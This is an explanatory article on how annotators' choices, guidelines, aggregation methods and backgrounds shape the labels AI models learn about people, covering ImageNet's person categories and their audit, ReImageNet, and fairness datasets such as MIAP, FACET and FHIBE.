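# How annotators' worldviews shape what AI models learn about people, their actions and what they perceive

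## How labels are made and how a model learns from them

Data annotation means attaching labels to pictures, film, sound or text so that a machine-learning model can learn to produce such labels. A person who does this is an annotator, and a model that does it is a machine labeller. In supervised learning, the standard method, engineers show a model many examples with the labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth, and adjust the model until its outputs come close to those labels. A model trained this way from scratch learns what a label means only from these examples. If the annotators took bowed heads for prayer, the model learns to treat a bowed head as evidence of prayer.

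Labels about people describe who is present ("woman", "child", "nurse"), what they are doing ("walking", "praying"), and what they see, notice or feel (for example, whether a pedestrian has seen an approaching car). A camera can record a man's bowed head, but not whether he is praying, and still less what he feels. Annotators guess the rest from their own experience of how people in such scenes behave, and that experience differs between people and between cultures. They often have to guess who is present too, since a picture seldom shows a person's job or age directly.

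### From a list of categories to a set of labels

Annotation starts with a label set, the fixed list of categories from which annotators must choose. Whoever writes the list decides what a person in the data can be or do. If it offers "praying" and "looking down" but nothing for grief, a grieving man gets one of those two labels, and no later step can recover the difference. The list's assumptions about what kinds of things exist and how they divide make up its ontology. Clients who order the data usually supply the list, but *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of commercial annotation, describes an exception at an Argentine company, where annotators made up their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. They quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they counted. Vehicles are easier to sort than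 people, but the annotators still had to decide whether ambulances and police cars were separate categories.

The wording of the guidelines, the written instructions for applying the label set, affects the labels more than one would expect. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed paid online workers pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and short comments from the internet. Some participants answered whether certain features were present, such as whether an outfit exposed a lot of skin. Others read a rule forbidding those features and judged whether the item broke it. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, with 20 people per item in each condition. Although the two procedures are logically equivalent, the answers about features implied a violation more often than the direct judgments did, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments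 and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The gap remained when the researchers told the first group what the judgment was about, such as clothes for an office or school.

Models trained on the answers about features were harsher than human judges on new items. They lost about as much accuracy as if 50 to 95% of the training data had been removed. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgment could harm someone, which is plausible, though their experiment did not test it. Whatever the reason, an engineer who wants to enforce a dress code and asks annotators "is the skirt short?" does not learn whether they think the skirt breaks the code.

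Labels reflect what the annotators take for granted, such as which gestures belong to worship, what counts as rude and what a teacher looks like. A project that recruits annotators in one country gets the views common there. Replacing people with machine labellers does not remove the problem. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), summarising recent studies, notes that labels from language models only partly match human patterns of disagreement, and that the mismatch differs from model to model.

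The layout of the annotation screen can also affect the labels, even when nobody intends it to. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators in the US to one of five layouts and had the same 3,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language under each. When both questions were on one screen, 26.8% of the annotations were "hate speech", compared with 33.5% when annotators went through all their tweets for hate speech and only afterwards for offensive language. The share for offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the layouts. Models trained on the five sets of labels gave different predictions for new tweets, and those trained on one-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language, whichever layout the test labels came from.

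When several annotators label the same item, dataset builders merge their answers into one training target. This step is called aggregation, and the usual method is majority vote. Those who use it assume that the item has one right answer and that the majority has found it.

### What training does with the labels

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, outputs a probability p_k for every category k in the label set. Let q_k be the share of annotators who chose category k. Training adjusts the model so as to lower the cross-entropy, averaged over all items:

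L = −Σ q_k log p_k

L is large when the model gives a low probability to a category that many annotators chose. To find its lowest point, take just two categories, "praying" and "looking down", and write q for the share of annotators who chose "praying" and p for the model's probability of "praying". Then

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), with slope dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. The same result holds for any number of categories because the cross-entropy equals H(q) + D(q‖p), an identity that *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) uses to argue for training on shares. The first term, H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k, depends only on the annotators' answers. The second, D(q‖p) = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative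 and is zero only when p and q are the same. The model with the lowest cross-entropy therefore reproduces the annotators' shares, whether or not the annotators were right.

A soft label is a training target that keeps the share of annotators who chose each category. Majority vote instead sets the target q to 1 for the winning category and 0 for all others before training begins, so loss is lowest when the model is completely certain of the winning category.

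In an invented example, annotators label a clip of a man with his head bowed as either "praying" or "looking down". Annotators from group A choose "praying" with probability 0.2, and those from group B with probability 0.9. If the pool is 90% group A and 10% group B, the expected share of "praying" labels is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the pool is split evenly, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

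| Group A's share of the pool | Expected share of "praying" (soft label) | Majority label in a large sample | Chance that five random annotators return "praying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | looking down | 13% |
| 60% | 48% | looking down | 46% |
| 55% | 51.5% | praying | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | praying | 59% |

The clip is the same in every row. The majority label flips once group B makes up more than three-sevenths of the pool (about 43%), so a small change in recruitment can turn the target from 0 to 1 while the soft label moves by a few points. The last column is closer to practice, since few projects pay for more than a few votes per item. With five annotators, the label depends partly on which annotators happened to be working that day.

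Soft labels solve only part of this problem. A soft label of 27% accurately describes a pool of annotators that is nine-tenths group A, but a model trained on it will learn that figure as if it described people in general. A soft label of 55% also does not show whether two groups read the posture differently or everyone leaned slightly towards prayer. Distinguishing these cases would require a record of who gave which answer.

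Still, keeping the shares has measurable benefits. Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on sentence pairs, on polite and impolite text, and on photographs chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' shares on all three, reducing the divergence from 0.596 to 0.406 on the photographs, from 0.367 to 0.319 on the sentence pairs and from 0.430 to 0.361 on politeness. (They report an average reduction of 32% in their summary, but these reductions average about 20%.) Accuracy rose on the sentence pairs and did not change detectably on the other two, so soft labels mainly helped the models' uncertainty match the annotators' disagreement.

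In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained models on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by many people. When the models learned from the majority vote, their confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The gap was 1.9 points when they learned from soft labels, which record each label's share of the votes. It was also 1.9 points when they learned from one annotator's vote per picture, drawn at random at every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh explain the match by proving that these last two methods have the same training objective in expectation. The harm therefore comes from the information lost when the minority's votes are discarded before training, not from the use of single labels.

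The last step is testing, which usually relies on labels made in the same way as the training labels, so assumptions shared by both sets go unnoticed. In the invented example, a model trained on labels from the mostly-A pool answers "looking down", and this is marked correct because the test labels come from the same pool. Singh and colleagues point out that accuracy also favours false confidence, because a model that is certain of the majority answer on a 60–40 split can score higher than one whose probabilities reflect the split. A partial remedy is to report results separately for items on which annotators agreed and items on which they disagreed, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does for models that handle both pictures and text.

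Worse, test labels may come to depend on the model being tested if annotators see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 annotators to assign themes to quotations from community discussions, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The majority vote of unaided annotators included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81 to 87% among annotators who saw the proposals, depending on how the screen presented them. Scoring the models against the aided annotators' labels instead of the unaided annotators' raised GPT-4's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.79, with no change to either model. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and counts both missed labels and false alarms. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data", as a reason for getting vaccinated, to 4 quotations, while those who had read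 GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. Annotators with suggestions took no less time than those without.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and viewpoint

Annotators disagree for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or misreading the guidelines, and correcting these improves the data. The data may also be ambiguous, as when a man's face is out of the frame and nobody could tell what he is doing. Or annotators may see a clip equally well but differ in what they take a bowed head to mean. More careful work removes mistakes but not differences in viewpoint, and a better camera angle may not remove those differences either.

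In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that machine learning had wrongly treated all disagreement between annotators as noise, and named the legitimate part "human label variation". Such arguments led to perspectivism, the view that some disagreement is information worth keeping in data, models and tests. Acting on that view requires distinguishing variation from error, which is difficult.

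In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation errors from valid disagreement by asking annotators to judge their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and marked which ones made sense. They upheld 88.6% of their own labels, but 37.6% of the pairs had at least one label that none of the annotators who gave it still upheld. After those labels were removed, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. The researchers had picked pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary text, but the data clearly contained both errors and valid disagreement.

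A statistical model from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, gives each source its own term. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

- μ_j, the meaning of the item that annotators share
- δ_ij, the annotator's own stable reading of that item
- β_j, the difficulty or ambiguity of the item
- ρ_i, the annotator's standing habits, such as strictness or lack of expertise
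- σ_ijt, passing lapses from tiredness or distraction.

δ captures viewpoint, β captures ambiguity, and σ and part of ρ capture mistakes. Chew and colleagues applied a simpler version of the model to the same 500 sentence pairs, and the results depended on what they counted as an error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, differences between items mattered most (a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 for differences between annotators). When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, differences between annotators dominated (1.19, against 0.05 for items). The 1.19 estimate is shaky because there were only four annotators. Still, the reversal shows that someone has to decide what counts as a correct label before anyone can use statistics to attribute errors to items or annotators.

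*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes the same difficulty as a common form of circular reasoning, in which researchers conclude from disagreement that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Researchers can avoid this by asking annotators for their reasons or by asking them the same question twice, though both take extra work. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between AI-written answers, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

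### Disagreement about birds

Annotators disagree about everyday objects as well as about hate speech. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested labels that include "bird", "pizza" and "canoe". Ten entrants in an open contest searched a large public image collection for pictures that they thought a machine labeller had got wrong, and submitted 10,668 valid picture-label pairs. Annotators from the US, India and Canada then judged whether each label applied. Neither "yes" nor "no" reached a two-thirds majority for 38.5% of all pairs. The same was true of more than half of the "bird" pairs (1,433 out of 2,781).

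The contest rewarded hard cases, so annotators would agree far more often on ordinary photographs. They split over paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. They could see what these pictures showed but disagreed about whether it counted as a bird. For one artistic depiction, two-thirds of the American annotators accepted the label, 60% of the Canadians rejected it, and all the Indian annotators were unsure. But each picture had only a few annotators from each country, and across the whole dataset country mattered least of the three factors compared. After the researchers allowed for individual annotators' habits, the form of the task alone explained 7.9% of the remaining variation, the label 5.7% and the country 1.0%. The figure for country may well be low, because the three countries were chosen for their wide use of English and are not a broad sample of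 cultures.

In a second round, annotators judged whether a machine's answer was correct instead of judging the picture directly. The result changed for 35.8% of the 8,326 pairs in both rounds. Nearly all of these pairs moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no. But the second round also used different people, none of them from Canada, so some of the apparent effect of wording may be due to the change in annotators.

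### A review of 346 papers

Each study described so far isolates one step. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process by reviewing papers from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning, language technology, human–computer interaction and AI ethics. A keyword search narrowed 30,897 papers to 3,043, a reading of titles and abstracts left 489, and a full reading left 346. Three researchers looked for recurring themes in those 346 papers.

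The paper divides the process into decisions made before labelling and decisions made after it. Those made before include recruitment, pay, annotators' devices, the label set, and the automatic filters that select data before any person sees it. Those made after include aggregation, documentation and evaluation. Several of the paper's findings fit the experiments above. Annotators increasingly check a machine's labels instead of producing their own, and tend to confirm whatever looks plausible. Majority vote can override smaller groups. In one study the paper cites, changing the make-up of a panel altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, which is the same effect as in the praying example, but in real data. The paper also reports that workers who fear losing their pay guess what the client wants to hear, and that datasets keep labels indefinitely although people's labelling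 habits change with events.

The review found that 252 of the 346 papers (72.8%) dealt with settings in the Global North, broadly the rich industrial countries, and 35 (10.1%) with the Global South. These figures describe the settings researchers studied, not where annotators work, and many annotators work in poorer countries.

Much else in the review is interpretation. Munir and colleagues call the idea of a single ground truth a fallacy, describe aggregation as a form of "epistemic violence", and hold that consensus typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Their review identifies themes and pools no effect sizes, so it cannot establish how often or how strongly such a default occurs. The selection of papers also somewhat favours their conclusion. A paper could pass the keyword search by using terms such as "positionality" or "epistemic justice", though neutral terms such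 as "label noise" also qualified, and the reviewers excluded journals, workshops and preprints. Their claim that purely mathematical aggregation erases nuance goes too far. A soft label is as mathematical as a majority vote, but it keeps the share of annotators who chose each label, and Munir and colleagues themselves recommend such label distributions.

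## ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures filed under nearly 22,000 nouns, became one of the most widely used datasets for training and comparing image-recognition models. Its nouns included 2,832 kinds of people, among them "beekeeper", "trumpeter", "snob", "loser" and "kleptomaniac". This way of classifying people was unplanned. The categories came from a dictionary and the pictures from search engines, and online workers matched pictures to categories by answering one narrow question at a time.

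### From a dictionary to labelled pictures

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, each standing for one concept, and places each concept under a broader one, so "coffee table" falls under "table" and "table" under "furniture". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts. Their first release included animals, vehicles, tools and flowers, but no people. By autumn 2011 the collection had grown to 21,841 concepts, including WordNet's branch for people.

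The team sent each concept's synonyms to several search engines, along with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept, of which perhaps one in ten fitted. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidates. Each worker saw a concept's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidates, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing defined.

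Workers disagreed more about some concepts than others, so the team varied the number of votes per picture. For each concept, at least ten workers voted on every picture in an initial sample. The team used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to show the concept, given its mix of yes and no votes. Two yeses and no noes meant 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. An independent group checked a sample of the animal and vehicle pictures and found 99.7% of them correct.

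### Why categories with no visible marks survived

Nothing in a photograph shows that someone is a philanthropist, yet many categories that can't be seen stayed in ImageNet. Disagreement among workers could have left these categories with no approved pictures, and Deng and colleagues did find some concepts for which no picture won a majority. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), whose team included two of ImageNet's original creators, tried to explain why so many remained.

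Categories like "philanthropist" survived partly because of ImageNet's scale, which Yang and colleagues put at over 160 million candidate pictures and more than 50,000 workers. A strict vote reduced the number of pictures in a category, but the category stayed as long as a few passed. If workers wrongly accept one candidate in a hundred, 10,000 candidates still yield 100 pictures labelled "philanthropist". Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a given thing. Yang and colleagues give most weight to the search engines, which return the most distinctive pictures for any word. A search for "Bahamian" brought up people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers could agree on those pictures, so the costume came to stand for the nationality.

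The form of the question made things worse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that workers could only accept or pass over a label supplied by the search query, and did not know what the other categories were. When Tsipras and colleagues asked workers about several possible labels for the same picture, one at a time, the workers often accepted labels that excluded one another, even for a picture of a single object.

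If workers had been asked to choose between "philanthropist", "retiree" and "grandfather" for a smiling old man, they might have noticed that the picture did not show which word was right. Workers who saw only "philanthropist" had no such prompt, and could object to the category only by leaving pictures unclicked. Extra votes could not fix this, because they measured only whether workers agreed with one another, and most workers would agree if they all imagined a philanthropist as an elderly man in a good suit.

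### The audit

Yang and colleagues began their audit of the person categories in September 2018, and in January 2019 they disabled downloads of the full dataset while they worked. They first looked for category names that were unfit to use. In 2009 the ImageNet team had removed concepts that WordNet described as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many insults were not labeled that way. For the audit, twelve graduate students from four countries read the names and definitions and marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. "Offensive" covered words such as slurs and profanity. "Sensitive" covered words that could hurt if someone applied them wrongly, including nationalities, religions and sexual orientations, and words with bad connotations such as "underling". The team told the students to err on the side of caution.

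The students flagged 1,593 categories as unsafe, which left 1,239. Most of the flagged words were considered sensitive, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", rather than slurs. The team announced in September 2019 that 2,394 categories were either safe or sensitive, which implies that only 438 of the flagged categories were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive.

Caution is reasonable where a wrong label can hurt someone, but twelve students in one university department still decided which words were "safe", and Yang and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed. They acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let the public report further categories. They also stress that "safe" means only that a word is not insulting, not that anyone can or should judge from a photograph whether it applies to someone.

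The next stage partly dealt with that problem. Yang and colleagues used imageability, a measure from the psychology of language of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Mechanical Turk workers rated each of the 1,239 remaining categories from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "swimmer" and "ballet dancer" as examples of very easy categories, and "liar" and "atheist" as examples of very hard ones. The team stopped collecting ratings for a category once three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the mean of the earlier ones, which took 8.8 ratings on average. They averaged each category's ratings and recommended keeping only categories that scored 4 or more.

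| Result of the audit | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

To catch careless raters, the team mixed in 20 test words with preset correct scores. "Skier", "nurse" and "bride" were supposed to get a 5, and "Utopian" and "agnostic" a 1. The team discarded all ratings from any worker whose root-mean-square error on these words was 2 points or more. This removes people who click at random, but it also builds the researchers' mental pictures into the ratings. A rater who has seen brides in many kinds of dress might well hesitate to give "bride" a 5, though only large errors on several words would get that rater excluded.

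Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a word can be easy to picture even when the people it describes share no visible marks. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, presumably because raters thought of their own. The students' instructions had listed "woman" as a sensitive category, yet "daughter", "sister" and "mother" all remained after both stages. Unfamiliar words scored low whatever they meant, so "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36. "Bridegroom" scored a perfect 5.0 because of imagery that Yang and colleagues call highly culturally biased.

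They also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories to test whether a model recognises categories more easily when people can picture them. The model was only slightly more accurate on those categories, getting 63.8% right on the ones that scored 4 or more for imageability and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The model reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts instead of people. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a category is visible, since a model can learn whatever the search engines returned.

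### ImageNet Roulette and the case against neutral categories

The person categories reached the public in September 2019, when the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened an exhibition in Milan and published the essay *Excavating AI* and a website called ImageNet Roulette. According to the essay, a visitor uploaded a photograph and software looked for a face in it. A model trained only on the person categories then returned the picture with a box around the face and a noun attached. The model could choose only from the labels in those categories, which included insults, so it labeled some visitors with insults. Crawford and Paglen intended this because they wanted people to see what happens when someone trains a model on such labels.

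The site did not show that products in use described people this way. Most research with ImageNet uses a subset of 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition. The only kinds of people in that subset are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, so a model trained only on it cannot label anyone a snob. (Crawford and Paglen wrote that the subset left out the person branch altogether.)

Crawford and Paglen also object to categories that aren't insulting. Anyone who trains a model on labelled pictures of people has to assume that each category is real and stable, and that its members share something visible. For many of ImageNet's categories, these assumptions are absurd. It had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", for example, though a promotion doesn't change how a person looks. A picture's meaning also depends on who is looking at it and when.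 Whoever writes the labels is therefore making a decision about other people, and they hold that no one can make it neutrally. Crawford and Paglen conclude that deleting offensive terms or balancing the groups shown will not fix the problem.

The audit supports the claim about neutrality, since someone had to decide that "orphan" was sensitive and "daughter" was not. But that does not make all lists equally bad. People who agree on little else can check whether a man is swimming, but they have no comparable way to check whether he is a failure. Crawford and Paglen themselves place nouns on a scale from descriptive to judgmental. Yang and colleagues conclude, more usefully, that whether it is ethical to label people depends on the application, and suggest that identifying swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified.

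The sharpest criticism of the essay came from Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan. He had helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen had used as their worked example of a training set. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objects that Crawford and Paglen treated very different collections as one kind of thing, although researchers had photographed some in laboratories with the subjects' consent and scraped others from the internet. His team made JAFFE in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, not to train a classifier. Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard, because they exhibited the women's faces without asking them while criticising others for using photographs without consent.

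A year later Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, went through the essay's statements about JAFFE one by one and called them straw men. Crawford and Paglen had written, for example, that JAFFE assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotion. Lyons replied that his team had described the expressions as posed, had 60 Japanese women rate every picture on six emotion words, and warned users that each expression was a mixture. He also reported that the journal *AI & Society* had reprinted the essay but had retracted it from its website by mid-2021.

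Lyons has a stake in the dispute, which he discloses, but he is convincing about why his team made JAFFE, and the complaint about consent is serious. The essay is more accurate about how people came to use the pictures, since other researchers later trained classifiers on JAFFE, the first of them with Lyons as a co-author. His criticism doesn't undermine the findings about ImageNet. He calls some of its labels "bizarre and demeaning" and accepts that some datasets rest on questionable assumptions. One of his own later studies also supports the essay's broader point: 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans recognised one of JAFFE's anger poses as anger.

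### What the clean-up left

In 2021 the ImageNet team released a version with only the 158 person categories. Crawford returned to it with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). They found that it still included "friend" and "stranger", although a photograph can't establish either relationship. It also kept 25,593 pictures from deleted categories, now under other labels. "Sleeper" included candid pictures of people asleep on trains, and "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic.

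Luccioni and Crawford blame the notion of safety, which they say the audit never defined. That is a little unfair, since the students had definitions and examples to work from. A simpler explanation is that the students judged only the words. The word "model" is harmless, and the check for offensiveness did not require anyone to look at the pictures in the category.

A larger problem is that hardly anyone adopted the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a popular public library, all trained on some form of the full ImageNet. Only one had used the 2021 version, although 20 of the models came after its release. Twenty-four had used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offered. Crawford and Paglen had warned in 2019 that taking a dataset offline does not remove existing copies and makes their influence harder to trace.

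The survey covers one library, ends in 2023, and does not measure harm. Engineers often adapt such models to new tasks and replace the list of possible outputs, so users may never see the old nouns. The survey also does not test what the models retain from having learned those nouns.

### ReImageNet

ReImageNet, the latest overhaul, dates from August 2026. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 pictures in the validation set, which researchers use to score models on the 1,000-class subset. They did not change the person categories or relabel the training pictures, and they state in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that their work does not address ImageNet's problematic categories or the origin of its pictures.

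Seven annotators trained by the team worked through the classes in related groups. They drew a box around each object and could give a picture several labels. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, on roughly 6,000 pictures, of which nearly 1,900 contained nothing on the list of classes. A third of the pictures needed more than one label.

Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as toy guns and faces in mirrors. The team decided to give such objects their ordinary label, but also to mark toys, drawings and sculptures as "rendition" and images in mirrors or water as "reflection". Annotators elsewhere had disagreed about whether a painted bird was a bird. Under this rule, annotators don't have to make that choice, because anyone who uses the data can decide later whether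 to count toys.

Other rules changed during the work. At first the annotators labelled every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. The team also rewrote definitions to match the pictures that searches had returned. For example, WordNet defines one class as a spike of grain, but most of its pictures show corn in the American sense.

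With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for general models that handle both pictures and text, but by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's own labels. Some of the rise comes from looser scoring, since any valid label now counts as correct. The difference between the two groups suggests that the models trained on ImageNet's labels had learned the quirks of the old labels. Tsipras and colleagues had already found signs of this in 650 pictures where most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. Models still predicted the official label for these pictures far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

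But the annotators also saw suggestions from models while they worked. In a later round of checking, which is still under way, the suggestions come from the same kind of general model that gained most. Volkov and colleagues concede that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators' decisions. The effect could be large, judging by Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

All seven annotators have European backgrounds, with roots in Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. Volkov and colleagues give the abaya, a loose robe worn by many Muslim women, as an example of a class outside the annotators' experience. The annotators studied such classes online, but the team accepts that cultural nuance may have been lost. The list of classes also still covers people only when they are diving, getting married or playing baseball. The new labels for one photograph of a fountain include a T-shirt and a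 sock, but the list has no general class for the person wearing them.

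## Gender, age and ethnicity labels on pictures of people

Datasets that label ordinary people are often made to test models for fairness. Engineers need pictures labeled by group to check whether a model works as well for women as for men, or for old people as for young ones. Either the person shown reports their own group, or an onlooker guesses it from the picture, which gives a perceived attribute.

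In two large datasets, the labels come from annotators looking at the pictures. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP), for which annotators labeled everyone in 100,000 photographs. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's dataset, which has labels for 49,551 people in 31,702 photographs. In Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), the labels come from the people in the pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in *Nature*.

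| | MIAP | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of these labels | onlookers | onlookers | the person shown |
| Gender | predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | more stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, outside the gender binary, cannot be determined | pronouns, in six categories |
| Age | young, middle, older, unknown | under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, cannot be determined | age in years, adults only |
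| Skin tone | none | ten shades | six types |
| Race or ancestry | none | none | ancestry, by 5 regions and 20 subregions |

Self-report is the better guide to who someone is, but a fairness test sometimes needs to know how others see that person. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite the argument that people are affected by the race others believe them to be. A security guard who follows a customer around a shop is reacting to the customer's looks, which the customer's own account of their ancestry would not capture. A label based on perceived race could capture this, provided nobody later mistakes it for a fact about the customer.

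### The people MIAP added

MIAP is a correction to Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs. In the original project, an image classifier proposed labels for each training picture and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes for only the most specific confirmed labels. The five labels for people were "person", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". If the first group confirmed "person" and "woman", the second group looked only for women. For example, in one photograph of a woman with several men in suits, the men got no boxes.

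Gender categories affected whether the data recorded a person at all. Even when annotators had confirmed all five labels, someone who did not clearly look like a man, woman, boy or girl could be left without a box. Age caused similar gaps, because English speakers disagree about when a girl becomes a woman. Schumann and colleagues also found a wedding picture with a box around the bride but not the groom, and a military picture with no box around a woman in uniform.

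For MIAP, annotators drew a box around every person before judging gender and age. They added missing boxes to 30,474 of the 100,000 pictures, and the total rose from 357,870 to 454,331 boxes. Missing boxes were more strongly associated with people annotators saw as feminine than with people they saw as masculine. The difference between pictures with and without missing boxes was 0.365 for feminine labels and 0.251 for masculine ones, on a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Schumann and colleagues suspect that the confusion between "woman" and "girl" was partly responsible.

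The guidelines warned annotators that norms of gender expression vary between cultures and change over time. They included pictures chosen to counter stereotypes, such as women with short hair, and told annotators to consider a person's whole appearance. This discourages snap judgments, but annotators still had to decide how to weigh conflicting cues, such as hair and clothing. The guidelines for age were firmer, telling annotators to choose the older category in borderline cases. This makes the labels more uniform by moving the boundary, so some people who could be either young or middle-aged are labeled "middle".

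The paper does not report the annotators' backgrounds, how many people judged each box, or how the team settled disagreements. These omissions matter most for "unknown", the gender label on 40% of the boxes. It can mean the person was too small or blurred to judge, or that the annotator saw the person clearly and thought neither "feminine" nor "masculine" fitted. In the public release, it can also mean the person looked young, because the team removed gender labels from everyone in that age category as a precaution.

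Schumann and colleagues left out "non-binary" because nobody can see gender identity in a photograph. That is a good reason not to label identity, but MIAP labels gender presentation, which onlookers can judge at least roughly. An androgynous appearance is as visible as a masculine one, but MIAP has no label for it.

### What FACET keeps from three annotators

FACET has a category for people whose appearance falls outside the gender binary. Annotators used it for 95 people, about 0.2% of the total. Few such people may appear in the pictures, or annotators may rarely have thought of using the label. Researchers cannot use FACET to tell these explanations apart, because only one annotator judged each person's gender.

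The dataset also labels 52 kinds of people, mostly by occupation, sport or pastime. Gustafson and colleagues started from the ImageNet person categories that Yang and colleagues had marked as safe. They decided against also using the imageability scores because "mother" is easy to picture but hard to verify. Their final list includes "nurse", "guitarist" and "prayer", meaning someone who prays. Annotators could add a second label when one was not enough, such as for a person in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse.

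Gustafson and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, and an appendix also lists Spain. Annotators first labelled sample pictures as training, and only those whose answers were close enough to the researchers' own could continue. The team also relied on this training to screen out annotators with a clear bias. It would catch someone who labelled carelessly or eccentrically, but not someone who shared the researchers' assumptions. An annotator who judged age or gender by different conventions might fail for that reason alone. Pass rates differed between regions, which upset the balance the team had planned, and the paper does not establish why they differed.

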